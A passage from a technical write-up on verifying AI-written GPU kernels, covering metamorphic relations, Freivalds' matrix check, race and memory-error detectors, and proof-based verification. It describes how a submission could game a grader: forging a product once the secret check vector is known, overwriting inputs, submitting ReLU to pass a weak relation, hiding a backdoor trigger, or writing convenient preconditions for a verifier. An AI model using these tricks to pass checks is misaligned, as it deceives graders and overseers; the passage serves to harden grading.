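The test with 20 in the last position is included because ordinary scores may not expose an entry missing from the sum. If all 16,384 scores are equal, leaving one out raises every output by 0.006%, which is within the contract's relative tolerance of 0.01%. With standard normal scores, a single row exposes the fault only about one time in six. A matrix of 64 rows would almost certainly expose it, but a kernel may use separate code for a single row, which the 64-row test would not run.

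The largest matrix takes up 4.3 gigabytes, and its 64-bit reference needs twice that. Since softmax treats every row separately, the grader can compute the reference a few thousand rows at a time.

If the contract allowed any row length, the plan would also need to include rows of lengths such as 1, 3, 7, 1,023 and 1,025, and the code would have to return correct outputs for them instead of errors. Some of those rows should contain only negative scores.

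## Adding relations that need no reference

Most tests in the softmax plan need the reference's output. A metamorphic relation instead compares runs of the submission with each other. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, define such a relation for a program P and n inputs as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

In the sine example, the input relation R_in is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation R_out is P(x₁) = P(x₂). If the inputs satisfy R_in and the outputs violate R_out, the program has a fault. *MR-COUPLER* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lets R_out refer to the inputs, which allows relations such as P(x) − P(−x) = x.

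*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique as a way to derive new tests from those a program has already passed. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for 25 and correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of the list, so it reports both numbers as missing.

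### When a relation adds to a reference

A relation adds little if the grader can run a trusted reference on the same inputs. Suppose the relation requires equal outputs for x₁ and x₂, and the submission is within a tolerance t of the reference on both. The reference's outputs are equal, so the submission's can differ by at most 2t. The relation can catch something new only if it allows a difference smaller than 2t. For example, doubling every entry of a matrix causes no rounding, so a deterministic kernel's product should double exactly, and the relation can reject any difference.

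Relations are more useful when the reference is slow or can't handle a large input. For the 65,536 × 16,384 softmax test, the grader could run the submission on the whole matrix, then on groups of 1,024 rows, and require the same results. A memory offset that overflows only on the full matrix would violate this relation. The extra runs take little time because the submission is faster than the reference.

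The reference may also be wrong. Veit cites a comparison of five hardware platforms in which Wen and colleagues found one faulty operator on their baseline, an NVIDIA system. A relation can expose such a mistake even if the submission copies it. For example, doubling the input should quadruple the variance v, but the InstanceNorm kernel returns v + 2c instead of v. With v = c = 0.00001, its output only doubles, from 0.00003 to 0.00006.

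Some shared mistakes violate no obvious relation. With rotary embeddings, the dot product of two rotated vectors should depend only on the distance between their positions. vLLM's faulty kernel paired the wrong entries but still rotated every pair by the right angle, so it satisfied this relation.

### Relations for the ten seeded faults

The ten faulty kernels from *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* show that whether a test catches a fault depends heavily on the choice of relation. The entries below follow from the formulas and ignore rounding. In each row, f is the kernel under test.

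| Fault | Relation | What the faulty kernel does | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax that pads rows with 0 (two kernels) | f(x + c) = f(x) | the padding adds the same amount to the sum whatever c is | yes, if the row needs padding |
| GELU without its factor of ½ | f(x) − f(−x) = x | the difference is 2x | yes |
| SiLU with sigmoid(2x) | f(x) − f(−x) = x | the difference is still x | no |
| SiLU with sigmoid(2x) | f(x) = −eˣ · f(−x) | at x = 1, the left side is 0.881 and the right side 0.324 | yes |
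| RMSNorm without the root | f(2x) = f(x) | the divisor quadruples, so the output halves | yes |
| L2 normalization without the root | f(2x) = f(x) | the divisor quadruples, so the output halves | yes |
| leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 instead of 0.01 | f(2x) = 2f(x) | the output doubles | no |
| leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 instead of 0.01 | f(−x) = −0.01 · f(x) for x > 0 | f(−x) is −0.1 · f(x) | yes |
| matrix product that keeps only its last block | (A + A′)B = AB + A′B | all three products keep the same block | no |
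| matrix product that keeps only its last block | AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂, with the inner dimension split in two | the right side keeps a block from each half | yes |
| attention without 1/√D | reordering the keys changes nothing | the output doesn't change | no |
| attention without 1/√D | a longer D with rescaled queries changes nothing | the scores double | yes |
| block-by-block attention without rescaling | reordering the keys changes nothing | the output depends on which block has the largest score | yes |

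For softmax, suppose a row needs k places of padding. The faulty kernel returns

exp(xᵢ) / (Σ exp(xⱼ) + k)

Adding c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(c) but doesn't change k, so the kernel gives different outputs for (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5). The relation holds when k is 0, so the test still needs a row that doesn't fill its block.

GELU(x) is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x because Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1. SiLU satisfies the same relation because sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) = 1. But sigmoid(2x) + sigmoid(−2x) is also 1, so the relation can't expose the faulty SiLU on any input.

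The leaky ReLU fault is harder to catch. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 is a valid function and satisfies every relation that holds for all slopes. Only a relation that contains the number 0.01 can expose the fault, so the tester has to take that number from the contract.

Adding matrices doesn't expose the fault in the matrix product that overwrites its running total, because the product is still linear in each matrix. Splitting the inner dimension does. For example, with blocks of two, the faulty kernel multiplies a row of four 1s by a column of four 1s and returns 2 instead of 4. It correctly returns 2 for each half separately, but the sum of those results is 4, which doesn't match its answer for the whole. If the kernel supports only one shape, filling the missing half with zeros keeps the fault hidden because linearity applies again. A grader can keep the shape and expose the fault by reordering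 the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way. This leaves the true product unchanged but puts different terms in the last block.

Attention compares a query vector with a list of key vectors, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the keys' value vectors. Reordering the keys, along with their values, therefore shouldn't change the result. Suppose there are two keys in separate blocks, one with score 3 and value 0 and the other with score 0 and value 1. The right output is 0.047. The kernel that doesn't rescale its running total returns 0.047 if the higher score comes first and 0.953 if it comes second. The relation fails even for correct kernels if a mask hides later keys from earlier queries, as in most language models, so the test has to run without that mask.

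Reordering can't expose the missing 1/√D, because the unscaled scores also move with their keys. The grader can instead double every entry in the queries, then append zeros to the queries and keys until the vectors are four times as long. The dot products and √D both double, so a correct kernel computes the same scores. The faulty kernel doesn't divide by √D, so its scores double. If the value vectors must have the same length, the grader pads them with zeros too and compares only the original columns of the output. Veit's attention contract allows lengths of 64, 128 and 256, so the test could use 64 and 256.

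Rounding complicates even the simple relations. Adding 1,000 to a score near 1 can introduce a rounding error of about 0.00003 because 32-bit numbers are spaced further apart near 1,000. Whole-number scores avoid this problem. More generally, Veit warns that a contract must state how much error each relation allows, or it will reject correct kernels.

### Why wrong functions can satisfy relations

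Each of the ten faults violates at least one relation in the table, but finding such a relation is easy when the fault is already known. A tester who didn't know about the faults might have checked only linearity for the matrix product and scaling for the leaky ReLU, and missed both faults.

Each relation is necessary for correctness, but many wrong functions also satisfy it. The function that always returns zero satisfies every relation in the table except f(x) − f(−x) = x. ReLU satisfies that one and is faster to compute than GELU. If that relation were the only check, an agent rewarded for speed would have a reason to submit ReLU. A kernel that computes L2 normalization instead of RMSNorm passes the scaling test, even though its outputs are too small by a factor of √n for rows of n entries.

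Checking a single output against known facts rules out some wrong implementations, including one that always returns zero. A softmax row must add up to 1, an RMSNorm row must have a mean square of about 1 before any learned weights are applied, and attention must return v if every value vector is v.

Several relations together can also determine the function completely. If f(x) = −eˣ · f(−x), then f(−x) = −e⁻ˣ · f(x). Substituting this into f(x) − f(−x) = x gives

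f(x) · (1 + e⁻ˣ) = x

so f(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is SiLU. A kernel that satisfies both relations for every x is therefore correct. But by then the tester has effectively written a reference, and might as well compare with it directly.

Generic relations can be very weak. Li, Yang and colleagues cite a study by Saha and Kanewala in which existing relations for machine-learning classifiers exposed only 14.8% of 709 mutants. Classifiers satisfy fewer exact laws than kernels do, so this figure isn't an estimate for kernel grading, but it is a reason not to assume that a relation is strong because it sounds reasonable. Li, Yang and colleagues derive relations from a program's mathematical structure instead of collecting examples. This lets them predict some blind spots, including faults that preserve scaling, such as the wrong leaky ReLU slope, and the prediction held in their tests. However,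 relations found by an evolutionary search did better than theirs in a direct comparison, so deriving relations systematically doesn't guarantee that they catch more faults.

### Freivalds' check for matrix products

Matrix multiplication has an unusually strong check that needs neither a reference nor a second run of the submission. Given matrices A and B and a claimed product C, Freivalds' check works as follows:

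1. Draw a random vector r.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

If C = AB, the vectors A(Br) and Cr are equal. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of rⱼ makes the errors in that row cancel. If each entry of r is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, a wrong product passes with probability at most ½. With k independent vectors, the bound is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for k = 10.

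*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example of a fault that the simpler check of comparing row and column sums misses. The correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and the faulty one has its columns swapped, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7), which leaves every row and column sum unchanged. Of the four possible 0–1 vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1) expose the fault, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't, so a vector chosen at random misses it with probability ½, which equals the bound. Drawing the entries of r from a normal distribution instead reduces the probability of a miss to zero in exact arithmetic.

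#### What the check costs

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n²(2n − 1) operations, which is n/3 times as many as the 3n(2n − 1) needed for one round of the check. At n = 4,096, the multiplication takes 137 billion operations and the check takes 101 million, about 1,365 times fewer.

The saving in time is smaller because GPUs handle long, narrow products inefficiently. Veit measured the check with ten vectors on NVIDIA's H100 GPU in 32-bit precision:

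| n | Time for the check, as a share of the full product |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 185% |
| 4,096 | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.48% |

Counting operations alone would give 0.7% at n = 4,096. These figures also depend on combining the ten vectors into one matrix. Multiplying by one vector at a time raised the figure at 4,096 to 55%. *Maverick* (2026) points out that the check saves nothing for a matrix times a single vector, since computing the answer again takes about as much work.

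The time saved hardly matters for an ordinary kernel benchmark, because the grader already runs the reference a hundred times to measure its speed. The check is useful when the matrices are very large, when a 64-bit reference is slow, or when the grader must verify many more products than it has time to recompute.

#### Keeping the vector secret

The submission must not have access to r until it has returned C. Otherwise, it can compute v = A(Br) with a few matrix-vector products and, if r₁, the first entry of r, is nonzero, return a matrix whose first column is v/r₁ and whose other columns are zero. Then Cr = v, so the check passes although almost all of C is wrong.

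*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version for untrusted GPUs that freezes the claimed C before drawing the secret vectors. It also ties the check to the exact contents of A and B. A grader needs the same precaution and should use its own copies of the inputs. Otherwise a submission could overwrite A with zeros, return zeros, and pass.

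Keeping r secret matters more than when it is drawn. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies the check to the weighted average in attention. Its system draws the vector in advance but stores it where the GPU can't read it. A grader that runs the submission in its own process can't easily hide r from it, so it is safer to draw r after the submission has returned its output, using a seed the submission can't predict.

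#### What rounding does to the check

With floating-point numbers, Cr and A(Br) differ slightly even if C is right, so the check needs a tolerance t. Ji and colleagues work out the effect for normally distributed r. Let s be the size of the errors in the worst row of C, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. One vector then misses the fault with a probability of at most

2Φ(t/s) − 1

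If s is 100 times the tolerance, the bound is 0.8%, and two vectors reduce it to 0.006%. If s is a tenth of the tolerance, the bound is practically 100%. Veit's measurements fit this pattern. When one entry was wrong, the check with 20 vectors never caught an error of half the threshold or less, and always caught an error of at least 1.5 times the threshold.

That threshold has to be larger than for an entry-by-entry comparison, because each entry of Cr combines the rounding errors of a whole row of C. For random matrices with n = 16,384, Veit measured a mean rounding error of about 0.0002 per entry. If the errors are independent, they add up to roughly 0.03 in each entry of Cr. The check would therefore miss an isolated error of 0.01 in C, which a careful comparison with a 64-bit reference could catch. It can still be stricter than a relative tolerance of 0.01, because typical entries in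 the product of two such matrices have a magnitude of around 128.

A grader can avoid rounding errors by using small whole numbers as matrix entries. If n is 4,096 and all entries lie between −60 and 60, no sum exceeds 14,745,600. That is below 2²⁴, so a kernel that adds up products in 32-bit precision makes no rounding errors, whatever order it adds them in. If the grader draws the entries of r from the whole numbers 0 to 65,535, its own 64-bit calculation is exact too. The tolerance can then be zero, and a wrong product passes the check with one vector with a probability of at most 1 in 65,536. Rounding to a coarser format such as TF32 doesn't change small whole numbers, so these inputs can't show whether the kernel rounds its inputs that way. The grader therefore needs ordinary random matrices as well.

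### The theory of self-testing

Freivalds' check verifies one output at a time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's theory of self-testing concerns what a tester can conclude about a program as a whole from relations between its outputs. Warmbrand (2003) summarizes the theory in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*.

Their best-known test is for linear functions. In its simplest form, the program P takes a string of n bits and returns one bit, and addition means adding each pair of bits without carrying. The tester draws random inputs x and y and checks whether

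P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y)

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states that if P passes with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction ε of inputs. So a program that passes 99% of the time matches some linear function on at least 99% of inputs. Most metamorphic relations have no such theorem, and a high pass rate on them doesn't limit how wrong the program may be.

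Even here the theorem doesn't identify which of the 2ⁿ linear functions P computes. The zero function is linear and always passes. The faulty matrix product also passes because it computes a linear function, though the wrong one. A further test has to distinguish the function the contract specifies from other linear functions. Multiplying A by the identity matrix should return A, so this test exposes the faulty kernel, which returns zeros in most of the columns.

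The tester can also use the theory to correct a program that is wrong on a few inputs. To find the value at x, the tester draws a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). The inputs x + r and r are each random on their own, so if P is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time, even if P is always wrong at x.

For a matrix product, a grader could compare the submission's answer for AB with (A + R)B − RB, where R is a random matrix. A kernel that treats one particular A specially would probably fail, because neither A + R nor R looks like A. But the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly to floating-point numbers. If R is much larger than A, rounding destroys digits of A, and if R is much smaller, A + R is still recognizable as A. The method also works only for functions with suitable algebraic structure, which excludes many operations in a neural network.

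### Relations proposed by language models

Writing relations takes some mathematical knowledge. A language model can help, but it may propose a relation that doesn't hold. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers usually guess relations or mine them from existing material, which leaves their validity uncertain. The paper presents mathematical optimization as a rare field with many provably valid relations. Tensor kernels seem to be another, since a few lines of algebra prove most of the relations in the table above.

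The best evidence on relations proposed by models comes from ordinary Java programs. Xu and colleagues' tool looks for pairs of methods that belong together, such as encrypting and decrypting a text, and asks a model for tests that relate them. For this pair, a test could check that decrypting an encrypted text returns the original. This relation exposes a real bug in which the encryption method ignored the key it received and used a default one.

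They tested the tool on 100 methods with four models and compared it with asking the same models for tests directly. They counted a test as a false alarm if it ran but failed on the latest version of the program, which they assumed to be correct.

| Model | False alarms, plain request | False alarms, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-coder-Flash | 20.7% | 12.6% |
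| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.7% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | 10.8% | 5.5% |

Passing on the latest version doesn't prove a relation is valid, so two people also checked one generated test for each method. They judged 89 of the 100 correct and 8 incorrect, and couldn't decide on 3. The incorrect ones mostly had coding mistakes or relations that failed on unusual inputs. These models are well behind current models, so the error rates are probably lower now.

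With its best model, the tool found 22 of 50 real bugs that human-written metamorphic tests had exposed, while the same model found 7 with a plain request. Much of the gain came from trying each relation on additional inputs, and without that step the tool found only 13 bugs. Finding many of the bugs it missed required knowledge of the wider project that the method's code didn't contain.

Having 8% of relations be invalid is tolerable when a developer looks at each failure, but not in a grader. If a grader used ten relations and each had an independent 8% chance of being invalid, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was. An invalid relation can make the grader reject every correct submission, while a tolerance that is slightly too tight causes only occasional failures.

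Xu and colleagues filter proposals with mutants, which are faulty copies of the program. They run each test with extra inputs on the original program and on the mutants, and discard the test if it passes less often on the original. Filtering cut false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5%, but the remaining tests missed two of the 24 bugs that the unfiltered tests found.

A kernel grader's author can filter proposed relations more strictly, because a reference is usually available at small sizes. The author can run each relation on the 64-bit reference and on several correct kernels, and discard any relation that one of them violates by more than rounding explains. Running the remaining relations on the mutants then shows which ones detect errors, since a relation such as f(x) = f(x) holds for every deterministic program. Someone should still derive the relations that pass from the operation's definition,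 because a relation may hold on all the inputs tried and fail on others. For example, doubling every entry leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged except in rows very close to zero, where the small constant that prevents division by zero affects the result.

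## Checking for races and memory errors

A submission can contain a data race or use the wrong memory and still return the right numbers every time the grader runs it. Better inputs, tolerances and relations do little to expose such faults, because they are all used to check the submission's output.

### Why the output can look right

A race that changes the result in 1% of runs has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of going unnoticed in five runs, and the grader would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume independent runs, but the threads may run in a safe order every time on the grader's GPU. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication with a missing barrier, in which one thread can overwrite data that another thread in its warp is still reading. A given GPU may always finish the read first, although NVIDIA's instruction set doesn't guarantee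 that order.

The order in which threads run can change with the hardware. The 32 threads of a warp used to advance in lockstep, and a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers relied on this to leave out barriers. Newer GPUs let the threads advance separately. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found races in the three fastest of the tutorial's seven kernels.

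A test may miss a race even when the race changes the result. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) report in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that KernelBench's check accepted a softmax kernel with a missing barrier. The task used rows of 393,216 entries, and its correct outputs are much smaller than the check's tolerance.

Comparing the output of several runs bit by bit, as one of Shah and Shrestha's gates does, can expose some races but also reject good code. Many correct kernels combine partial sums with atomic additions, in which a thread reads a number, adds to it and writes it back without interruption. No addition is lost, but the threads add in a different order each time, so the rounding differs. Rejecting such a kernel is right only if the contract requires identical bits, as the sample softmax contract does. For kernels that only add and multiply, the grader can avoid this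 problem by using small whole-number inputs, as in Freivalds' check. Sums of these numbers involve no rounding, so a difference between two runs proves a fault.

Uninitialized GPU memory contains whatever its last user left there, which in a test is often zeros. Vu and Tan found a kernel in Triton-distributed, a library for work spread over several GPUs, in which each block adds its share of a sum to a cell that is never set to zero. If the cell already contains c, the kernel returns s + c instead of the correct sum s. A grader can often expose this bug by filling the free memory with NaN before it calls the submission, since s + NaN is NaN.

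The grader misses writes outside the output tensor because it checks only the tensor's contents. One kernel in flash-linear-attention, a library of attention kernels, handles 4,096 entries per block. If the output has only 64 entries, the kernel fills them correctly and then writes another 4,032 numbers past the end, overwriting whatever is stored there. If the contract has the grader supply the output tensor, the grader can place a known pattern on both sides of it and check afterwards that the pattern is unchanged. This check doesn't catch writes that land beyond the pattern.

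Reading outside an array may have no visible effect. While checking an AI-written convolution kernel, Driscoll and colleagues found that 64 threads can read from a shared-memory array with 48 entries without an error. The last 16 threads got zeros, which the program never used. The kernel ran normally on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, but it isn't guaranteed to on the next.

### How Racer compares two kernels

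Vu and Tan's tool Racer, published in October 2026, looks for all these faults without relying on particular input values or a particular thread order. It works as follows:

1. It compiles the kernel and its reference to PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents.
2. It executes every thread of both kernels with a symbol in place of each input number, so that each output entry becomes a formula.
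3. For each entry, it subtracts one formula from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero.
4. If that fails, it looks for numbers that make the formulas differ, first by trying values and then with a solver.

The verdict is "equivalent", "inequivalent" with an input that demonstrates the difference, or "unknown". For the rotary-embedding bug in vLLM, the first output entry should be c·x₁ − s·x₂, but the kernel computes c·x₁ − s·x₃. The difference is s·(x₂ − x₃), which is 1 when s = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the kernels are inequivalent.

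Uninitialized cells get symbols too, so the faulty sum in Triton-distributed comes out as s + c and doesn't match s. Racer also records the address of every write, which exposes writes past the end of a tensor. To find races, it runs each thread up to the next barrier and records which locations the thread reads and writes. It reports any data race among these accesses, even if the order in which it ran the threads was harmless. It collects atomic additions separately and adds them up at the end. Their order doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, so correct atomic sums cause no false alarm.

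The team took 2,408 kernels from 41 GitHub repositories and compared them with independent implementations, simple references drafted by an AI agent, or the same kernels in other configurations that should give the same results. They found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were previously unknown, and developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of those. Race and memory reports exposed 35 of the 82 bugs, and differing formulas exposed 41. The team found the other six by inspecting kernels that Racer had left as "unknown".

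Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by why tests can miss them. The first four rows of the table are what they call the blind spots of differential testing. The last three columns count the bugs that other methods found or could find.

| Why a test can miss the bug | Example | Bugs | Ideal differential tester | Compute Sanitizer | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only special values trigger it | hardshrink is wrong only at 0.5 and −0.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
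| it depends on old memory contents, or on layouts and settings that tests don't vary | a sum starts from an uncleared cell | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| the kernel writes outside its output | 4,032 numbers too many | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| the error is smaller than the tolerance | InstanceNorm adds a constant instead of subtracting it | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| other reasons | rotary embeddings pair the wrong entries | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
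| **All** | | **82** | **47** | **18** | **9** |

The "other" row contains seven reads outside a tensor, four data races, one kernel that overwrites padding, and 40 bugs that an independent reference would expose. Neither NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer nor Volta, Driscoll and colleagues' equivalence checker, found any of the four races.

The figure of 47 comes from judging each bug on paper. Vu and Tan assumed a tester with unlimited computing time, an independent reference and a configuration that triggers the bug, so a real test suite would find fewer. But they also assumed the tester never changes the old contents of memory, never looks outside the output and keeps an ordinary tolerance. A carefully built grader can do better on all three points, and could even catch the InstanceNorm bug with a suitable input and tolerance.

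Compute Sanitizer found at least 14 bugs that the ideal differential tester would miss: the seven reads outside a tensor and the seven bugs in the second and third rows. Together, the two methods would find at least 61 of the 82 bugs but would still miss all four races.

The 82 to 47 result doesn't show that Racer is better at finding bugs, because the collection contains only bugs that Racer helped to find. Racer rejected 499 of the kernels, or 20.7%, for reasons such as memory addresses that depend on the input data or synchronization that it can't model. It also ignores rounding, so a kernel that loses accuracy by summing in 16 bits looks correct. The 82 therefore include no rounding errors and no bugs from the rejected kernels, where races may well be more common than in the rest. For 1,698 kernels, Racer proved equivalence in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in any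 other. Each proof holds only for the shapes and launch settings checked.

### What sanitizers and race detectors add

Compute Sanitizer runs the submission and reports memory accesses outside an allocation and races in shared memory. It needs no reference implementation or specification of what the kernel should compute. In Martínez and Sorensen's audit, it flagged the softmax kernel that KernelBench had accepted despite its missing barrier.

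Its race checker doesn't cover global memory, though, so it can't find races between blocks, which exchange data mainly through global memory. The sanitizer also misses many accesses that stay inside an allocation but leave the intended tensor. That happens easily in a PyTorch grader, because PyTorch usually reserves large regions of GPU memory and places many tensors in each. Martínez and Sorensen also saw the race checker report races in NVIDIA's own optimized matrix multiplications, and they thought these reports were probably false alarms. A grader's author should therefore run the sanitizer on trusted kernels before using it to reject anything.

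Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, compared several tools on two collections of small programs with planted faults:

| Tool | Memory errors found, of 56 | Races found, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | 20 | 9 |
| cuCatch | 40 | not tested |
| iGUARD | not tested | 1 |
| SuperCollider | not tested | 20 |
| KernelArmor | 56 | 14 |

Some of the same researchers wrote both collections, so the results may make their tools look better than they are. cuCatch, iGUARD and SuperCollider check a program while it runs, as Compute Sanitizer does. SuperCollider also covers global memory and races between kernels or between GPUs. KernelArmor analyses the code without running it. It found all 14 races that occur within a single kernel launch, the kind that matters most for grading one kernel, but it doesn't handle the other nine races.

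Tools that monitor a running program can miss races that don't occur during that run. *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector* (Nayak, Ghosh and Basu, 2026) tested 22 programs with 15 known races. One such tool, iGUARD, missed nine of the races because they did not occur during the runs it monitored. Tools that analyse the code can find these races, but they often report races that are impossible in practice. Up to about 79% of the reports from two older tools of this kind, GPUVerify and FaialAA, were false alarms.

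Many of those false alarms occur because the detector ignores the CPU code, which launches the kernel and limits its inputs. One kernel in Nayak and colleagues' collection copies the upper half of a matrix to the lower half. If the matrix had 32 rows and one column, several threads would write to the same place. But the calling code checks that the matrix is square, so each thread writes to its own cell. The team's tool, HGRD, analyzes both the CPU code and the kernel, and found all 15 races without a false alarm. A grader can similarly use the contract to tell the race detector which shapes and values are possible.

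*Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to memory bounds. In one fluid simulation, 256 threads each read one entry of an array whose length depends on the user's settings. With the smallest settings the array has 24 entries, so 232 threads read past its end. Compute Sanitizer can't report this error unless someone runs the program with such settings. The team's tool, SCuBA, compares the formula for the array's length with the formula for the thread's position and uses a solver to check whether the position can be too large. Across 20 programs, it found 45 bugs that Compute Sanitizer missed, with no false alarms.

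### KernelArmor and the repeated cache position

KernelArmor, published in November 2026, tries to prove that a kernel has no races or memory errors. It uses VerCors, a program verifier that checks permissions to access memory. Several threads may share permission to read a memory location, but a thread may write to it only if no other thread holds any permission for it. Barriers can pass permissions from one thread to another. If VerCors can show that every thread has permission for each read and write it performs, the kernel has no races.

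VerCors needs detailed annotations, which people find laborious to write, so a language model writes them:

1. A fixed program translates the CUDA code into a form that VerCors accepts, and stops if it finds a feature that it doesn't support.
2. The model, GPT-6 Astra in these experiments, adds annotations that specify what must hold when the kernel starts, what stays true in each loop, and which thread may use which memory.
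3. Another fixed program removes the annotations and checks that the remaining code is identical, byte for byte, to the code before step 2.
4. VerCors attempts the proof. If it fails, the model gets the error message and revises the annotations, within a limited number of attempts.

The result is "verified", "potential bug" or "inconclusive". One AI-written kernel that failed computes gradients for a cache where a language model stores earlier results. A list gives each word's position in the cache. For each word, the kernel reads the gradient at that position, copies it to the output and sets the cache entry to zero.

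Suppose the list is [0, 0], so that two blocks use entry 0, which contains 0.7. If both read it before either clears it, the output is (0.7, 0.7), which matches the reference. If the first block reads and clears the entry before the second block reads it, the output is (0.7, 0). KernelArmor exposed the race by adding the claim that the two blocks use different addresses, and VerCors rejected that claim.

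With the list [0, 1], the blocks use different entries, so they cannot race. A grader that always generates distinct positions would therefore never detect the fault, however often it ran the kernel. With repeated positions, it might detect the fault, depending on timing. Compute Sanitizer would not report the race, because it happens in global memory.

### How many potential bugs a contract could exclude

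Chatterjee and colleagues ran KernelArmor on 740 implementations, some of which contain several kernels:

| Implementations | Number | Verified | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generated solutions to KernelBench tasks | 648 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| SOL-ExecBench, with tasks from real AI workloads | 64 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| optimized production-grade kernels | 28 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **740** | **84 (11.4%)** | **582 (78.6%)** | **74 (10.0%)** |

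Of the 582 potential bugs, 311 are integer overflows and 175 are misaligned accesses, and many of those occur only with unusual inputs. If every potential bug is counted, more than three quarters of the implementations are unsafe.

One overflow occurs in a pooling kernel that multiplies an image's position in the batch by the number of channels. The counterexample uses position 65,536 and 32,768 channels. Their product, 2³¹, is just too large for a signed 32-bit integer. An input that large would take up at least 8.6 gigabytes, even with only one 32-bit number per channel of each image. Misalignment can occur when a kernel loads four 32-bit numbers at once, which requires a memory address divisible by 16. A newly created PyTorch tensor meets that requirement, but a view that starts at the tensor's second entry doesn't.

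A contract that limits input size and requires aligned tensors could exclude up to 486 of the 582 findings. The remaining 96, which include races, null pointers and invalid pointers, are 13% of all implementations. This is a rough estimate because Chatterjee and colleagues list each implementation under one main finding, so an overflow may hide a second bug. Some overflows also occur at sizes that users need. For example, the sample softmax contract allows a 4.3-gigabyte matrix, and a kernel that counts the matrix's bytes in a signed 32-bit integer would overflow and break the contract.

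The 78.6% is best read as the share of implementations that accept some input they can't handle safely, not the share that go wrong in ordinary use. Adding input checks that raise an error can often fix the problem, and the contract can require them.

KernelArmor's guarantee holds only under the stated preconditions, which a language model writes. The model could make a proof easier by assuming, for example, that cache positions never repeat, so a grader should take the preconditions from the contract.

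### Putting the verifier in the agent's loop

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested whether an agent can write fast kernels that pass the verifier. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 11 KernelBench tasks for eight rounds each, with seven separate attempts per task. In one version, the best kernel was the fastest one that matched the reference. In the other, a new best kernel counted only if KernelArmor verified it, and the agent saw the reason for each rejection.

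All 77 attempts with the verifier ended with a verified kernel, and their average speedup was 99% of the average without the verifier. Kernels for two matrix tasks were 13% and 6% faster with the verifier, perhaps by chance, while those for the other nine tasks were about 3% slower on average. The true loss may therefore be closer to 3% than to 1%, which is still small.

Without the verifier, only 12 of the 77 final kernels were safe by KernelArmor's standard. None of the faults it reported in the others occurred at the benchmark's own shapes, so the standard check could not have found them. Keeping only the verified kernels from those attempts afterwards would have left just 31 attempts with a kernel, often a slow one. For LayerNorm, a normalization task, the speedup would have dropped from 8.3× to 1.74×. Giving the agent the verifier's feedback works much better because most repairs are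 minor. Typical repairs were using 64-bit integers for sizes and loading numbers one at a time when a tensor is misaligned.

The prompt also needs to tell the agent what the verifier can handle. In early trials on the two matrix tasks, the agent wrongly assumed that KernelArmor would reject calls to NVIDIA's matrix library, and reached speedups of only 2.2× to 2.6×. After the team added one sentence to the prompt saying such calls were allowed, the speedup rose to about 21.5×.

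### The case for proof

Martínez and Sorensen argue that testing can never be good enough for AI-written kernels. Their strongest example is a kernel that computes softmax correctly but runs other code when its input contains particular hidden values. If the trigger is two specific 32-bit numbers in the first two entries, there are 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and no realistic number of random tests will find the right one. They propose that submissions include a proof that a computer can check.

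Kuiper is a language in which the programmer writes a GPU kernel together with a specification of its result. The language rules out races and memory errors, and a verifier checks the proof that the kernel meets its specification. Kuiper then translates the program into CUDA. With human guidance, AI agents used Kuiper to write verified solutions to all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks, though most of the solutions are slower than they could be.

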